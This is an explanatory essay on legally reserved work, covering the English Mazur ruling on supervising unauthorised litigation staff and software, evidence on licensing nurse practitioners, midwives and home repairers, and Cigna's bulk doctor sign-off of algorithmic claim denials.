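The Mazur case, which changed the meaning of England's list of reserved legal activities, began as a debt claim. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover about £50,000 that it said two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, owed it. *A sigh of relief* (Skelton, 2026) reports that Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation signed the particulars of claim, the document setting out the case, but did not hold a practising certificate. Mazur and Stuart objected that an unauthorised person was conducting the litigation.

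English law firms have long used unqualified staff for this kind of work. Victorian solicitors had "managing clerks", whose successors include paralegals and many legal executives. The 2007 Act expressly allows unauthorised people to prepare land documents or probate papers under the direction and supervision of an authorised colleague, but it has no matching exemption for conducting litigation.

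In September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon ruled in the High Court that unauthorised staff could support an authorised person who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. A paralegal could therefore fill in a claim form for a solicitor who then decided to issue the claim and did so, but would commit a crime by issuing it under the solicitor's general supervision.

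Sheldon adopted this distinction from submissions by the Law Society and the SRA. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), many of whose members did this work, first heard of the case when the judgment came out. *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* (Miller and Nelson, 2026), written by CILEX's solicitors, describes what followed. Personal injury firms reorganised their work, as did law centres, which give free legal help to poorer people. The law centres' network warned that the ruling might threaten the survival of some centres. Lawyers had to work out how much "support" a paralegal could give before it became a criminal offence.

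CILEX had not been a party to the case, but English courts sometimes let a non-party appeal against a judgment that harms it. The Court of Appeal gave CILEX permission in November 2025 and heard the appeal in February 2026.

### What the Court of Appeal decided

The Law Society first argued that an authorised person had to carry out or at least approve beforehand every step that counted as conducting litigation. It later joined the Solicitors Regulation Authority in accepting that unauthorised staff might sometimes take such steps without prior approval, under strict protocols.

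CILEX's lawyers used that concession against them. The lawyers argued that if a paralegal may issue a claim that no solicitor has approved, the paralegal cannot be the one "carrying on" the litigation. The only logical explanation, they said, is that the solicitor is still responsible for the claim. They argued that if responsibility is what matters, nothing in the Act limits delegation to the few cases that the SRA was willing to allow.

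On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed and reversed the High Court in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026). The judges were Sir Geoffrey Vos, Sir Colin Birss and Lady Justice Andrews. Birss's conclusions, in paragraph 187, distinguish two phrases in the Act. "Conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, such as issuing a claim. To "carry on" the conduct of litigation is to direct and control those tasks and take responsibility for them. The crime is carrying it on without authority, so an unauthorised person may perform any of the tasks on behalf of a solicitor who remains responsible.

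Birss allowed delegation only if the solicitor keeps both formal responsibility for the work and the professional duties that go with it. Delegation also requires "proper direction, management supervision and control", and how much depends on the circumstances. Sometimes the solicitor will have to approve a step before anyone takes it, but in routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample may be enough. The court left the details to the regulators.

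Andrews explained that when the conditions aren't met, the question is whether the unauthorised person "is in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If not, that person is committing an offence. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) warns that the solicitor would be committing one too, and advises firms to record how they supervise, since saying "my door is always open" is unlikely to be enough. The court has since revised the text of its judgment in ways that the barrister Exall calls "small but significant" in *Would be appellant fails to comply with seven day deadline* (2026).

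According to Miller and Nelson, the argument was about the wording and history of the statute, not whether clients do worse when supervised staff handle their cases. The ruling is therefore good evidence of what English law permits, but it gives little reason to think that the arrangement is safe. Birss relied partly on the fact that solicitors had always delegated, but that does not show that they delegated carefully.

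### From the task to the person responsible

Under the High Court's rule, an inspector could in principle ask who had issued the claim and look up whether that person was authorised. After the appeal, the inspector has to find out who was actually in charge. Two paralegals might issue identical claims, one lawfully and the other not, because one's solicitor reads a sample of the files every week and the other's hasn't read any for months. Ontario's psychotherapy rule has a similar weakness, since the same conversation can be lawful or unlawful depending on how ill the client is.

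The High Court's rule would not have been easy to apply either. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* limits conducting litigation to formal steps such as issuing, filing and serving court documents. Courts have held that it is unlikely to include advising on the case, writing to the other side, gathering evidence or instructing experts. It probably also excludes signing a statement of truth, which vouches for the facts in a court document, so the signature that started the dispute may not have been a reserved act on its own. An inspector who saw only the formal steps would miss most of the decisions that determine the outcome of a case.

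The appeal court's rule at least directs attention to those decisions. It also keeps legal help cheaper, which matters to the clients of a law centre. The drawback is that everything now depends on supervision, and the job of defining it fell to the SRA, which had just lost the argument. *Unpicking the Mazur muddle* (2026), published by Brick Court Chambers, where the Legal Services Board's barrister practises, notes that the regulators had "vigorously resisted" the outcome.

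The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) published new guidance on supervision in June 2026 in response to the Mazur ruling. The guidance grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Under the new version, *Effective supervision*, solicitors must be able to show that they directed the progress of every case. They can give instructions for each case or set up a standard process that sends anything unusual to them. For simple, low-risk work, checking a small sample of files may be enough, but the sample has to include files that the junior person did not ask anyone to look at.

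In a fictional example that the SRA presents as a model to learn from, a solicitor supervises three legal executives, who manage five paralegals handling small road-accident claims. The solicitor writes the templates, reviews data on every caseload, audits the work and meets the executives weekly. Paralegals may summarise a medical expert's report, but the solicitor decides whether it helps the claim. The SRA rejects another arrangement, in which a solicitor with a full caseload looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months.

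A third example shows supervision failing without anyone noticing. Six paralegals use a template to advise buyers about leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but the firm does not change the template, and the paralegals don't realise they are supposed to read the leases. The partner in charge checks none of the outgoing advice, and the mistake lasts for more than five years. The firm is fined £15,000.

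The SRA says it may act when an unauthorised person makes the substantive decisions, sets the strategy, or deals with the court as if responsible for the case. This is a sensible description of someone who has taken over a case. But the people best placed to notice when this happens work inside the firm, and they may have little reason to report it.

### Could software take every step?

England's list of reserved activities does not stop a company from selling a chatbot that gives legal advice or writes wills, because anyone may do both. The Act also does not settle whether a machine may judge, because it does not count judging as a legal activity. Litigation raises a harder question.

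A firm that recovers unpaid invoices might use software to read the invoice, write to the customer, gather the evidence, draft the claim, file it at court and serve it. Writing the letters and gathering the evidence are probably not reserved activities, but filing and serving the claim are, so a solicitor must carry them on.

The ruling in *Mazur* concerned unauthorised people, and software is not a person. No court in these cases has yet had to decide how to treat software. One could treat it as the solicitor's tool, in which case the solicitor is conducting the litigation, or by analogy with a paralegal, in which case the solicitor has to supervise it. Under both approaches, the requirement is much the same, and the solicitor must really be directing the case. Software could then probably carry out every formal step of a routine claim, provided that a solicitor had designed the process,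 checked enough of the results and taken the unusual cases. A solicitor who let the software choose the strategy and never checked its work would not meet the requirement under either approach.

The SRA's brief guidance on AI requires firms to ensure that AI-assisted work receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" and that an authorised individual keeps ultimate responsibility. It doesn't specify whether someone must review every document or only a sample, which may be enough for a paralegal's routine work.

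If the software prepared 500 claims a day, a solicitor who spent five minutes reviewing each would need almost 42 hours. Checking only a sample would make the job manageable but would often miss rare mistakes. A fault that affected one claim in 200 would turn up in a random sample of 20 only about one time in ten. Over a working year, the same fault would affect several hundred defendants or clients.

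Other parts of the guidance were written with human subordinates in mind. Supervisors are supposed to talk directly with the people they supervise, who should be open about their capacity and raise problems well before a deadline. Software can escalate a case that meets a written condition, and a modern AI system may also spot cases that nobody foresaw. But a solicitor can't assume that it will recognise the limits of its own competence, just as the paralegals with the outdated template didn't recognise theirs.

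### The lawyer as a fuse

Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee and runs a legal technology company, thinks this arrangement could turn lawyers into fuses, which are there to fail when something goes wrong in a circuit, not to direct the current.

Datoo starts from the fact that work once done by one lawyer is now split among paralegals, outside suppliers and AI systems. The law still requires a single name on the document and a person to hold accountable. As the tasks multiply and speed up, the named lawyer has less control over the result but remains fully responsible for it. Eventually an AI system may select the next procedural step, write the pleading and trigger its filing, with only nominal review by the lawyer. Datoo asks whether such a lawyer is still conducting the litigation or "merely absorbing responsibility for a process driven elsewhere".

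Keeping a "human in the loop" is therefore not enough. Lawyers who don't understand how a system produces its output, or who have no time or authority to challenge it, are not really exercising judgment. Datoo considers the outcome preventable if firms give the responsible lawyer enough knowledge, time and power to intervene, and does not want them to avoid AI.

A defender of the *Mazur* ruling could reply that the law already forbids using solicitors as fuses. Solicitors who only lend their names do not direct or control the work, so by Birss's test they are not carrying on the litigation, and the arrangement is unlawful. The defender could add that the liability has a purpose. Unlike a fuse, lawyers can inspect the system, insist on better checks or refuse to sign, and the risk of losing their careers over a bad claim gives them every reason to do so.

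The first half of this reply is right about the law, but it relies on somebody discovering the breach. People outside the firm can't tell whether a solicitor studied a claim or approved it with little scrutiny. The Toronto clinic that printed prescriptions under an absent doctor's stamp was also breaking its regulator's rules, and this was exposed only by an anonymous call.

The second half is truer of some kinds of work than of others. Courts have treated case citations invented by AI as failures by the lawyers who presented them, and a lawyer can prevent this by looking up each case. The threat of punishment should work because the check is easy and an opponent has a strong motive to find the mistake. Datoo's worry seems most justified where errors are rare, subtle or slow to appear. Even a lawyer who fears punishment may miss such errors, and one working for a high-volume firm may not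 have the power to slow the system down.

Reserving responsibility for a task, rather than the task itself, also removes an unwritten limit on the number of claims a firm can bring. When solicitors could rely only on people, that number depended on how many people the firm could hire and manage. When software does the tasks, the solicitor's attention is the only remaining limit, and a firm under pressure to grow will be tempted to give each case less of it. A regulator could cap the number of cases for which one person may be responsible. The SRA instead asks firms to consider how many people each supervisor can handle, which has no obvious meaning when one system does the work.

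### Whether to rewrite the list

Mayson and Marley then asked what a properly reasoned list would contain. Legal Futures reported that they favoured reserving more activities, although Mayson had expected to propose fewer. They also wanted lawyers to earn authority for reserved work through separate accreditation, recorded on their practising certificates.

The Legal Services Board can recommend changes to the list, but its one attempt to add an activity was refused in 2013. By March 2023 its staff saw little point in trying again on a larger scale. Violet and McCrone agreed with earlier critics that the list lacked a consistent justification based on risk. They thought it should ideally be revisited in a fundamental review of the legislation, and expected action on the list to achieve little without one. The Board's research had found some harm to customers of unregulated providers, but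 not enough to justify the cost of a full review, which the government would probably treat as a low priority.

They recommended checking instead that the existing regulators were dealing with risks the list leaves out, such as the handling of clients' money. Their paper does not discuss AI. Three years later, *Mazur* made the conduct of litigation depend on direction and control. The SRA's two paragraphs are the only official account of what that requires for software.

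## Nurses, midwives and home repairs: did restricting the work protect the public?

England's test of 101 wills was too small to show whether solicitors wrote better ones than unregulated will-writers. Economists have had far more data on other restricted occupations, including over a million emergency visits and four decades of American death statistics. They have good evidence that licensing midwives saved lives, and some evidence that strict licensing of home repairers mainly raised prices. Their results on nurses seem to contradict each other.

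Much of that contradiction arises because the studies compared different things. Studies that compare workers treating similar patients show who does the task better, while those that compare a state before and after it loosens its law show what happened to everybody, including people who had been going without treatment.

### What American states reserve for doctors

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with a master's degree or doctorate in advanced clinical work. Their training is similar across the United States, but their legal powers vary by state. In the most permissive states, they may diagnose patients, order and interpret tests, and prescribe medicines under their own licence. In others, a doctor must supervise or collaborate with them throughout their careers.

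*Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2017) gives examples from the restrictive states. In Georgia, a doctor had to delegate prescribing authority under a written protocol. Virginia let nurse practitioners prescribe only as part of a patient care team, and South Carolina required a written agreement with a doctor. These rules, rather like Ontario's medical directives, governed the nurse's relationship with a doctor. They did not require the doctor to see every patient, so a doctor could sign off in name only.

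The requirement can also stop a nurse from working at all. Alexander and Schnell mention nurse practitioners who could not find or afford a willing doctor, and others who had to move or stop practising when their doctor moved, retired or died.

By January 2015, 24 states and the District of Columbia let nurse practitioners prescribe independently. A state may restrict some parts of the job but not others, so the American Association of Nurse Practitioners sorts states into full, reduced and restricted practice. *Enhancing Psychiatric Mental Health Nurse Practitioner Practice* uses these categories to compare five states.

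### A million visits to veterans' emergency departments

In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health system run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision at its facilities, regardless of state law. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) used this change to compare nurse practitioners with doctors in emergency departments. The paper was revised in December 2025 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026.

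Doctors and nurse practitioners do overlapping work, but doctors train for much longer. After university, a doctor spends four years at medical school and at least three in residency. A nurse practitioner can qualify with one or two years of graduate study after a nursing degree, and needs no residency. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as doctors.

The departments sent nurse practitioners healthier patients, who were younger and had fewer chronic illnesses, so a simple comparison of patients would make the nurse practitioners look better. Their patients left sooner, cost less, and were less likely to need a preventable hospital stay, meaning one for a condition that good earlier care can usually keep under control. Chan and Chen therefore needed patients who had ended up with one profession or the other by chance.

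They used the duty roster as the source of that luck, because managers generally set it months ahead, before they could know who would fall ill. Suppose a hospital has a nurse practitioner on duty one Tuesday but not on another Tuesday in the same month. The patients who arrive should be much the same on both days, but more of them will see a nurse practitioner on the first. If 20 more patients in every 100 do so, and the average stay for all 100 is 3.6 minutes longer, then those 20 patients account for the whole increase, as long as nothing else differs. Each of them stays 18 minutes longer.

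Chan and Chen applied this reasoning to 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 departments between January 2017 and January 2020. They adjusted for the year, month, day of the week and hour at each department. The table shows the simple averages beside their estimates.

| Outcome | Nurse practitioners' patients | Doctors' patients | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor |
|---|---:|---:|---|
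| Time in the department | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 18 minutes longer (11%) |
| Cost of the visit | $813 | $978 | $66 higher (7%) |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.25 percentage points higher (20% of the average) |

The method would fail if days with more nurse practitioners were unusual in some other way. Chan and Chen looked for signs of this and found very few. Patients were about equally old and ill however many nurse practitioners were on duty, and the doctors had similar track records. The estimated cost difference also stayed at about 7% when Chan and Chen adjusted for every combination of eight groups of patient characteristics. In the simple comparison, the same adjustments shrank the nurse practitioners' apparent saving from 30% to 10%, so much of that saving came from seeing healthier people.

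The most worrying result is that there was about one extra preventable hospital stay for every 400 patients nurse practitioners treated. If visits were longer and costlier only because nurse practitioners were more thorough, their patients should have done better afterwards.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. About 1.2% of all patients died within 30 days, and the study's margin of error ranges from over a quarter fewer deaths under nurse practitioners to about a tenth more.

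Nurse practitioners also asked for 11% more formal consultations than doctors and ordered more scans and X-rays. They were 20% less likely to prescribe opioids but slightly more likely to give antibiotics to patients with common infections. Chan and Chen think this could be a sensible response to having less diagnostic skill. Clinicians who are unsure whether a patient needs a drug should avoid prescribing it if a wrong prescription could cause addiction, but should prescribe it if a missed infection could kill. Even with these precautions, the nurse practitioners' patients came back with infections more often.

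The gap in length of stay was about half as large among clinicians who had seen about a hundred more cases of the same condition than average. The gap in preventable hospital stays did not narrow with experience.

Nurse practitioners' lower salaries did not cover the extra cost of their care. Chan and Chen estimate that sending a quarter of the VHA's emergency patients to nurse practitioners instead of doctors would add $197 million a year in medical spending, or $129 million after the savings on pay. The range around the first figure runs from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. Smith's interview with Chan, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, gives both figures without the range. The American Medical Association, which published the interview, represents doctors and campaigns against independent practice by nurses.

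Professional organisations had objected to the 2022 version, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. One person quoted in the article said that, given the shortage of nurses, the focus should be on improving how the professions work together.

### Which patients to keep for doctors

A state that wanted to reserve only part of emergency care for doctors would probably start with the sickest patients. Chan and Chen's cost estimates support that choice. Nurse practitioners added 7% to the cost of a visit for patients with fairly few other illnesses, 12% for the most complex quarter of patients, and 25% for those with the most dangerous diagnoses, such as heart attacks and kidney failure. If the VHA assigned nurse practitioners only the least complex quarter of its patients, the net cost would fall from $129 million to $29 million a year.

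Preventable hospital stays followed the opposite pattern. Nurse practitioners increased these stays among the less complex patients but had no clear effect on them in the most complex quarter. Among patients with the most dangerous diagnoses, nurse practitioners reduced preventable stays by three percentage points. They kept those patients in the department about twice as long as doctors did and admitted many more of them to hospital, and this extra care may have prevented later problems.

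Reserving the most serious cases for doctors would therefore save the most money, but it would not prevent the extra hospital stays among patients whose cases looked easy. A cautious clinician can ask for help or admit the patient when a case is obviously serious, but has no reason to do either without realising that it is serious.

The estimates for single diseases are too rough to guide a list of reserved cases. For heart attacks, the estimated rise in admissions is 123 percentage points, which is impossible.

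### The overlap between the professions

Individual clinicians differ widely around these averages. Chan and Chen used the roster again to estimate how much each clinician added to the cost of a case, including the visit, any admission and any preventable hospital stay afterwards. By their estimates, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be less costly than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time, compared with 50% if the professions were equally costly.

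This measures spending, so it doesn't mean that 38% of nurse practitioners are safer than the average doctor. But it does show that you can't tell much about an individual from a professional title. A doctor one standard deviation costlier than average raised the cost of a case by 21%, about three times the average gap between the professions. The VHA still paid by title. The two professions' wages barely overlapped, and within each profession, the more productive clinicians were not better paid.

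Reserving emergency care for doctors would exclude many nurse practitioners who provide it at lower cost than some of the doctors it would allow. Judging each clinician by their results would be better, but that requires data on many patients per clinician and a way to adjust for differences between those patients. A regulator has no such data for someone who has just qualified, but it can check their title on the first day.

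The study is also a limited guide to the law because Chan and Chen did not observe any emergency departments run by nurse practitioners alone. The VHA's departments had to keep at least one doctor on duty at all times. Chan and Chen found no sign that the nurse practitioners' results depended on which doctors were present, but the nurse practitioners could always consult one.

More importantly, the study compared unsupervised nurse practitioners with doctors. American states that restrict nurse practitioners usually require a doctor to supervise or collaborate with them, not replace them. The study doesn't show whether that would have prevented any of the extra hospital stays. In the interview with Smith, Chan says the effect of supervision still needs research.

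### When the alternative is no treatment

Alexander and Schnell studied what happened when states began letting nurse practitioners prescribe without a doctor's involvement. They identified when states made this change between 1990 and 2014, then compared changes in mental health in those states with changes over the same period in states whose law stayed the same.

Mental health is a good place to look for benefits because many Americans have trouble finding a prescriber. Nearly a third of the population lived in areas with too few mental health providers, and psychiatrists are less likely than other doctors to accept insurance. Few nurse practitioners specialise in psychiatry, but about two-thirds of those in general practice treat anxiety or depression.

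After the law changed, people reported 0.17 fewer days of poor mental health a month, a fall of about 5%. Deaths related to mental health, which include suicides and accidental poisonings, also appeared to fall, but that estimate is imprecise. The gains were larger and clearer in counties with too few psychiatrists, where these deaths fell by a further 11% and suicides by a further 7%.

These results are weaker evidence of cause and effect than Chan and Chen's, because legislatures chose when to change their laws. If a state expanded other mental health services at about the same time, those services may explain part of the results. But the details fit the explanation that nurse practitioners were reaching people who had been going without treatment. The largest increases in the use of antidepressants and antipsychotics were among people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people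 with low incomes.

Other studies of state laws have found mixed results. Alexander and Schnell report that Stange (2014) found only modest increases in the use of health care when nurse practitioners gained more power to prescribe. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that people used more primary care where nurse practitioners could both practise and prescribe independently. Chan and Chen note that the same study also found some evidence of better-quality care.

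All of this is consistent with the emergency department results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people in a county need treatment and its doctors have time for 100. Of every 100 people treated, 80 get better if they see a doctor and 70 if they see a nurse practitioner. Ten fewer people would get better if nurse practitioners replaced the doctors, but 70 more would if nurse practitioners treated the 100 people the doctors have no time for. Which outcome is closer to reality depends on how many doctors the county has and how employers use the new freedom.

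Opioid prescribing shows how the two comparisons can differ. In the VHA's emergency departments, a given patient was less likely to receive opioids from a nurse practitioner than from a doctor. But Alexander and Schnell found that opioid prescriptions increased when states let nurse practitioners prescribe independently, presumably because more people could write them.

Even in emergency care, Chan and Chen do not conclude that hospitals should stop hiring nurse practitioners. Adding them to the existing doctors would shorten waits, which matters in a crowded department. About nine-tenths of the additional spending would go on extra medical care and the rest on the nurses' pay.

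The kind of care matters as well as the number of doctors. In primary care, where patients are usually less ill, researchers have mostly found little difference between nurse practitioners and doctors. Hebert, Douglas and colleagues (2020) followed 806,434 VHA patients whose primary care doctor had left, and compared those reassigned to a nurse practitioner with those reassigned to another doctor. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that costs and clinical outcomes were similar. It describes the reassignment as independent of the patients' health, but Chan and Chen think differences between the patients limit what the study can show.

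Currie and Zhang (2025), in *Doing More with Less*, also studied VHA primary care, with something closer to random assignment. According to Chan and Chen, the study found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, taken together, may do no worse than doctors.

However, the doctors in Hebert and colleagues' study left between 2010 and 2012, and Currie and Zhang's data end in February 2017. Nearly all of this care therefore came before or just after the VHA stopped requiring supervision. Good results from that period could mean that nurse practitioners did not need supervision, or that supervision was working. Older randomised trials don't settle this either, because they were mostly small, some with fewer than ten clinicians in each profession, and usually followed patients for a year or less.

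### Midwives and the first licences

The nurses in all of these studies already had years of training and a licence, whereas the evidence on midwives comes from a time when many midwives had neither.

In 1900, American women usually gave birth at home with a single attendant. About half had a doctor, and most of the others had a midwife. Most states did not yet require midwives to hold a licence. Around 700 women died for every 100,000 live births, nearly half of them from puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could carry on their hands and clothes.

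States began licensing midwives at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared changes in maternal deaths between 1900 and 1940 in states that had introduced a licence with changes in states that had not. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7% to 8%. Midwives attended perhaps 40% of births before the First World War, so if the laws affected only their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

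Anderson and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that hygiene, which was improving across the country, was improving fastest in the states that passed midwife laws. Better hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, but they found no such fall. Maternal deaths had not begun to drop before the laws took effect, and the laws did not coincide with a faster move to hospital births. The estimate from city records, adjusted for each city's own trend, was similar at 6.7% but less certain.

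States often required little training. Mississippi set no exam and did not require midwives to have attended a school. Officials there judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult cases. California required both a diploma and an exam. Even the lightest requirements seem to have reduced deaths by about 5%. The effect looked larger in states that required a diploma, but the difference could be due to chance.

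Many of these laws also reserved particular acts for doctors. California and several other states banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and New York, Maryland and West Virginia did not let them perform vaginal examinations. In New Jersey and Washington, midwives had to call a doctor if labour became abnormal. Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of the laws as a whole, so their results don't show how much of it came from teaching cleanliness and how much from reserving acts for doctors. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8% and other maternal deaths by about 7%, which suggests that the laws did more than improve hygiene.

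The results do not support giving doctors a monopoly on attending births. Studies from the period found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors often used forceps unnecessarily and came to births from patients with contagious diseases. Many doctors of the time nevertheless wanted a monopoly, and they blamed midwives for puerperal fever and proposed abolishing the occupation. They were right that untrained midwives were dangerous, but giving all midwives' work to doctors might well have killed more women.

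Licensing did not noticeably reduce the number of midwives either. Census records show a small increase in women who gave midwifery as their occupation, which may be due to chance. The records largely leave out neighbours and relatives who attended a birth or two a year, so some of these women may have stopped attending births without the census showing it.

The benefits were greatest in states with large black populations, where more mothers relied on midwives. Licensing also seems to have reduced deaths among non-white infants by almost 10%. Anderson and colleagues are less confident about the infant finding, because there were many other public health campaigns to reduce infant deaths at the time.

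### Tightening a licence that already exists

Later changes to health care licences have had much less effect on patients. Anderson and colleagues review several studies of them. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) found that US Air Force recruits from the states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better dental health than other recruits, although basic dental work may have cost more in those states. In Markowitz and colleagues (2017), requiring certified nurse midwives to work under a doctor had no visible effect on birth weight or injuries to babies, but increased caesarean sections. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stopping nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs made no difference to infant deaths and was associated with higher prices for children's check-ups.

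It makes sense that the first requirement would do the most good. Basic training can stop someone from attending births with dirty hands, but once everyone has that training, further requirements prevent fewer dangerous mistakes. They can still raise prices by keeping people out of the occupation.

A licence can also open up an occupation. Using birth records from 1989 to 2021, Kiser found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began licensing midwives who were not nurses. The effect was largest among college-educated mothers and low-risk pregnancies. Kiser found little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or babies. These mothers could choose a modern hospital instead, which was seldom a realistic option in 1900.

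### Home repairs and online reviews

The evidence on home repairs is about customers' choices and satisfaction. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues used records from a large online platform where people look for home improvement workers. The platform showed customers other people's reviews and whether it had verified the worker's licence.

Customers responded more to reviews than to the licence, and a separate survey of consumers outside the platform supported this. Farronato and colleagues also found some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. If so, a licence is less useful to a customer who can read many reviews.

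They then compared states with stricter and looser licensing rules. States with stricter rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied and did not hire more. The lack of extra hiring suggests that people did not think strict licensing guaranteed better work, since one would expect that belief to make them more willing to buy.

But customers can be satisfied with bad work, as England's will-writing test suggested. A homeowner may not learn that an electrician wired the kitchen badly until there is a fire years later. The findings are therefore good evidence against strict licensing for work that customers can judge, such as painting, but much weaker evidence about work with hidden dangers. They also come from comparing stricter rules with looser ones, so they don't show what would happen if a state let anyone rewire a house.

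### Where restriction seems to help

The case for restricting work is strongest when mistakes can kill, many workers have little training, and customers can't see the danger. Early midwifery met all three conditions. Lack of training seems to matter most, because emergency medicine is also dangerous and its patients can rarely judge their treatment, yet the difference between trained nurse practitioners and doctors was modest on average. This rule is tentative because the strongest evidence that licensing saves lives comes from one occupation a century ago.

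The rule also doesn't account for how many doctors are available. Alexander and Schnell's results suggest that a restriction can do harm where there are too few doctors, even if doctors are better at the work. A law that protects patients in one county could therefore hurt them in another.

All of these studies are about licensing people, and none tested a ban on machines. A midwife barred from practising could often return after some basic instruction, and part of the benefit presumably came from what she learned. A law that permanently bars AI systems from a task is more like the proposal to abolish midwifery, and Anderson and colleagues studied no state that abolished it.

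Chan and Chen found good and bad clinicians in both professions. A bad clinician harms only the patients that person sees, but every copy of an AI system can share the same fault. However, a regulator could test one version of the system on thousands of past cases before it treats anybody, which is not possible with a newly qualified nurse.

The argument from scarcity could apply even more strongly to AI than to nurses, because software can serve far more people at little extra cost. But it depends on the software being better than no treatment. Alexander and Schnell could largely assume that nurse practitioners were, since they had already passed their exams. For an AI system, someone would have to compare patients who used it with patients who saw a clinician and patients who got no help. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is an early chance to collect some of that evidence.

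## Doctors' sign-off on health insurance denials

In the emergency departments that Chan and Chen studied, the clinicians legally allowed to treat patients did treat them. But software can also end up doing a task that is officially reserved for humans. Many American states require a doctor's review before a health insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds. According to a 2023 investigation, software at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, picked out claims to refuse and doctors signed the refusals in bulk.

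### Why the denial needs a doctor

Health insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment that is not medically necessary, which roughly means that the patient's condition doesn't call for it. Under prior authorisation, the insurer decides before the treatment. Otherwise, it may decide when the bill arrives.

California's Health and Safety Code, as it stands in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve a request. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify one for reasons of medical necessity. A wrong denial can leave a patient untreated or with an unexpected bill, while a wrong approval costs the insurer some money. Insurers also save money by refusing, so it makes sense to give that decision to someone who has medical training and could lose their licence.

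### How Cigna denied claims in bulk

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. One patient in the story, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test. A Cigna medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company, had signed the denial letter.

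The refusal came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses that justified each test or procedure, and software compared incoming claims with the list. Cigna could pay matching claims automatically. The software marked the rest for denial and sent them to a medical director. Former employees said that medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The system didn't need advanced AI, and Cigna had adopted it more than a decade earlier.

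Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors made most of the denials. One denied 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, explained that a nurse normally screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, and that refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore saved money by paying for cheap tests, until PxDx made refusing them cheap. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after officials estimated in 2014 that it would then refuse over 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, less than the normal review would have cost, so refusing these claims was worthwhile only if Cigna spent very little on reviewing them.

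Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that he had no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, although documenting one generally requires a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors signed off in name only, on a far larger scale than with the Toronto clinic's prescription stamp. Nobody has published an error rate for the 300,000 denials, so it is harder to tell how many patients lost money they were owed. Muney said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and a careful doctor might have refused many of them too.

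### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them.

The company gave more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit that patients brought in California in July 2023. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. Cigna's description doesn't mention the patient's medical records, so the two sides disagree partly about what happened and partly about what counts as a review.

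Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was necessary. Cigna argued that it had followed the plans because medical directors used the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Drozd wrote that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plans' plain language. Drozd also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of California's rule that only a clinician may deny a request. Drozd added that, on the patients' account, doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, which was too short even to oversee the algorithm.

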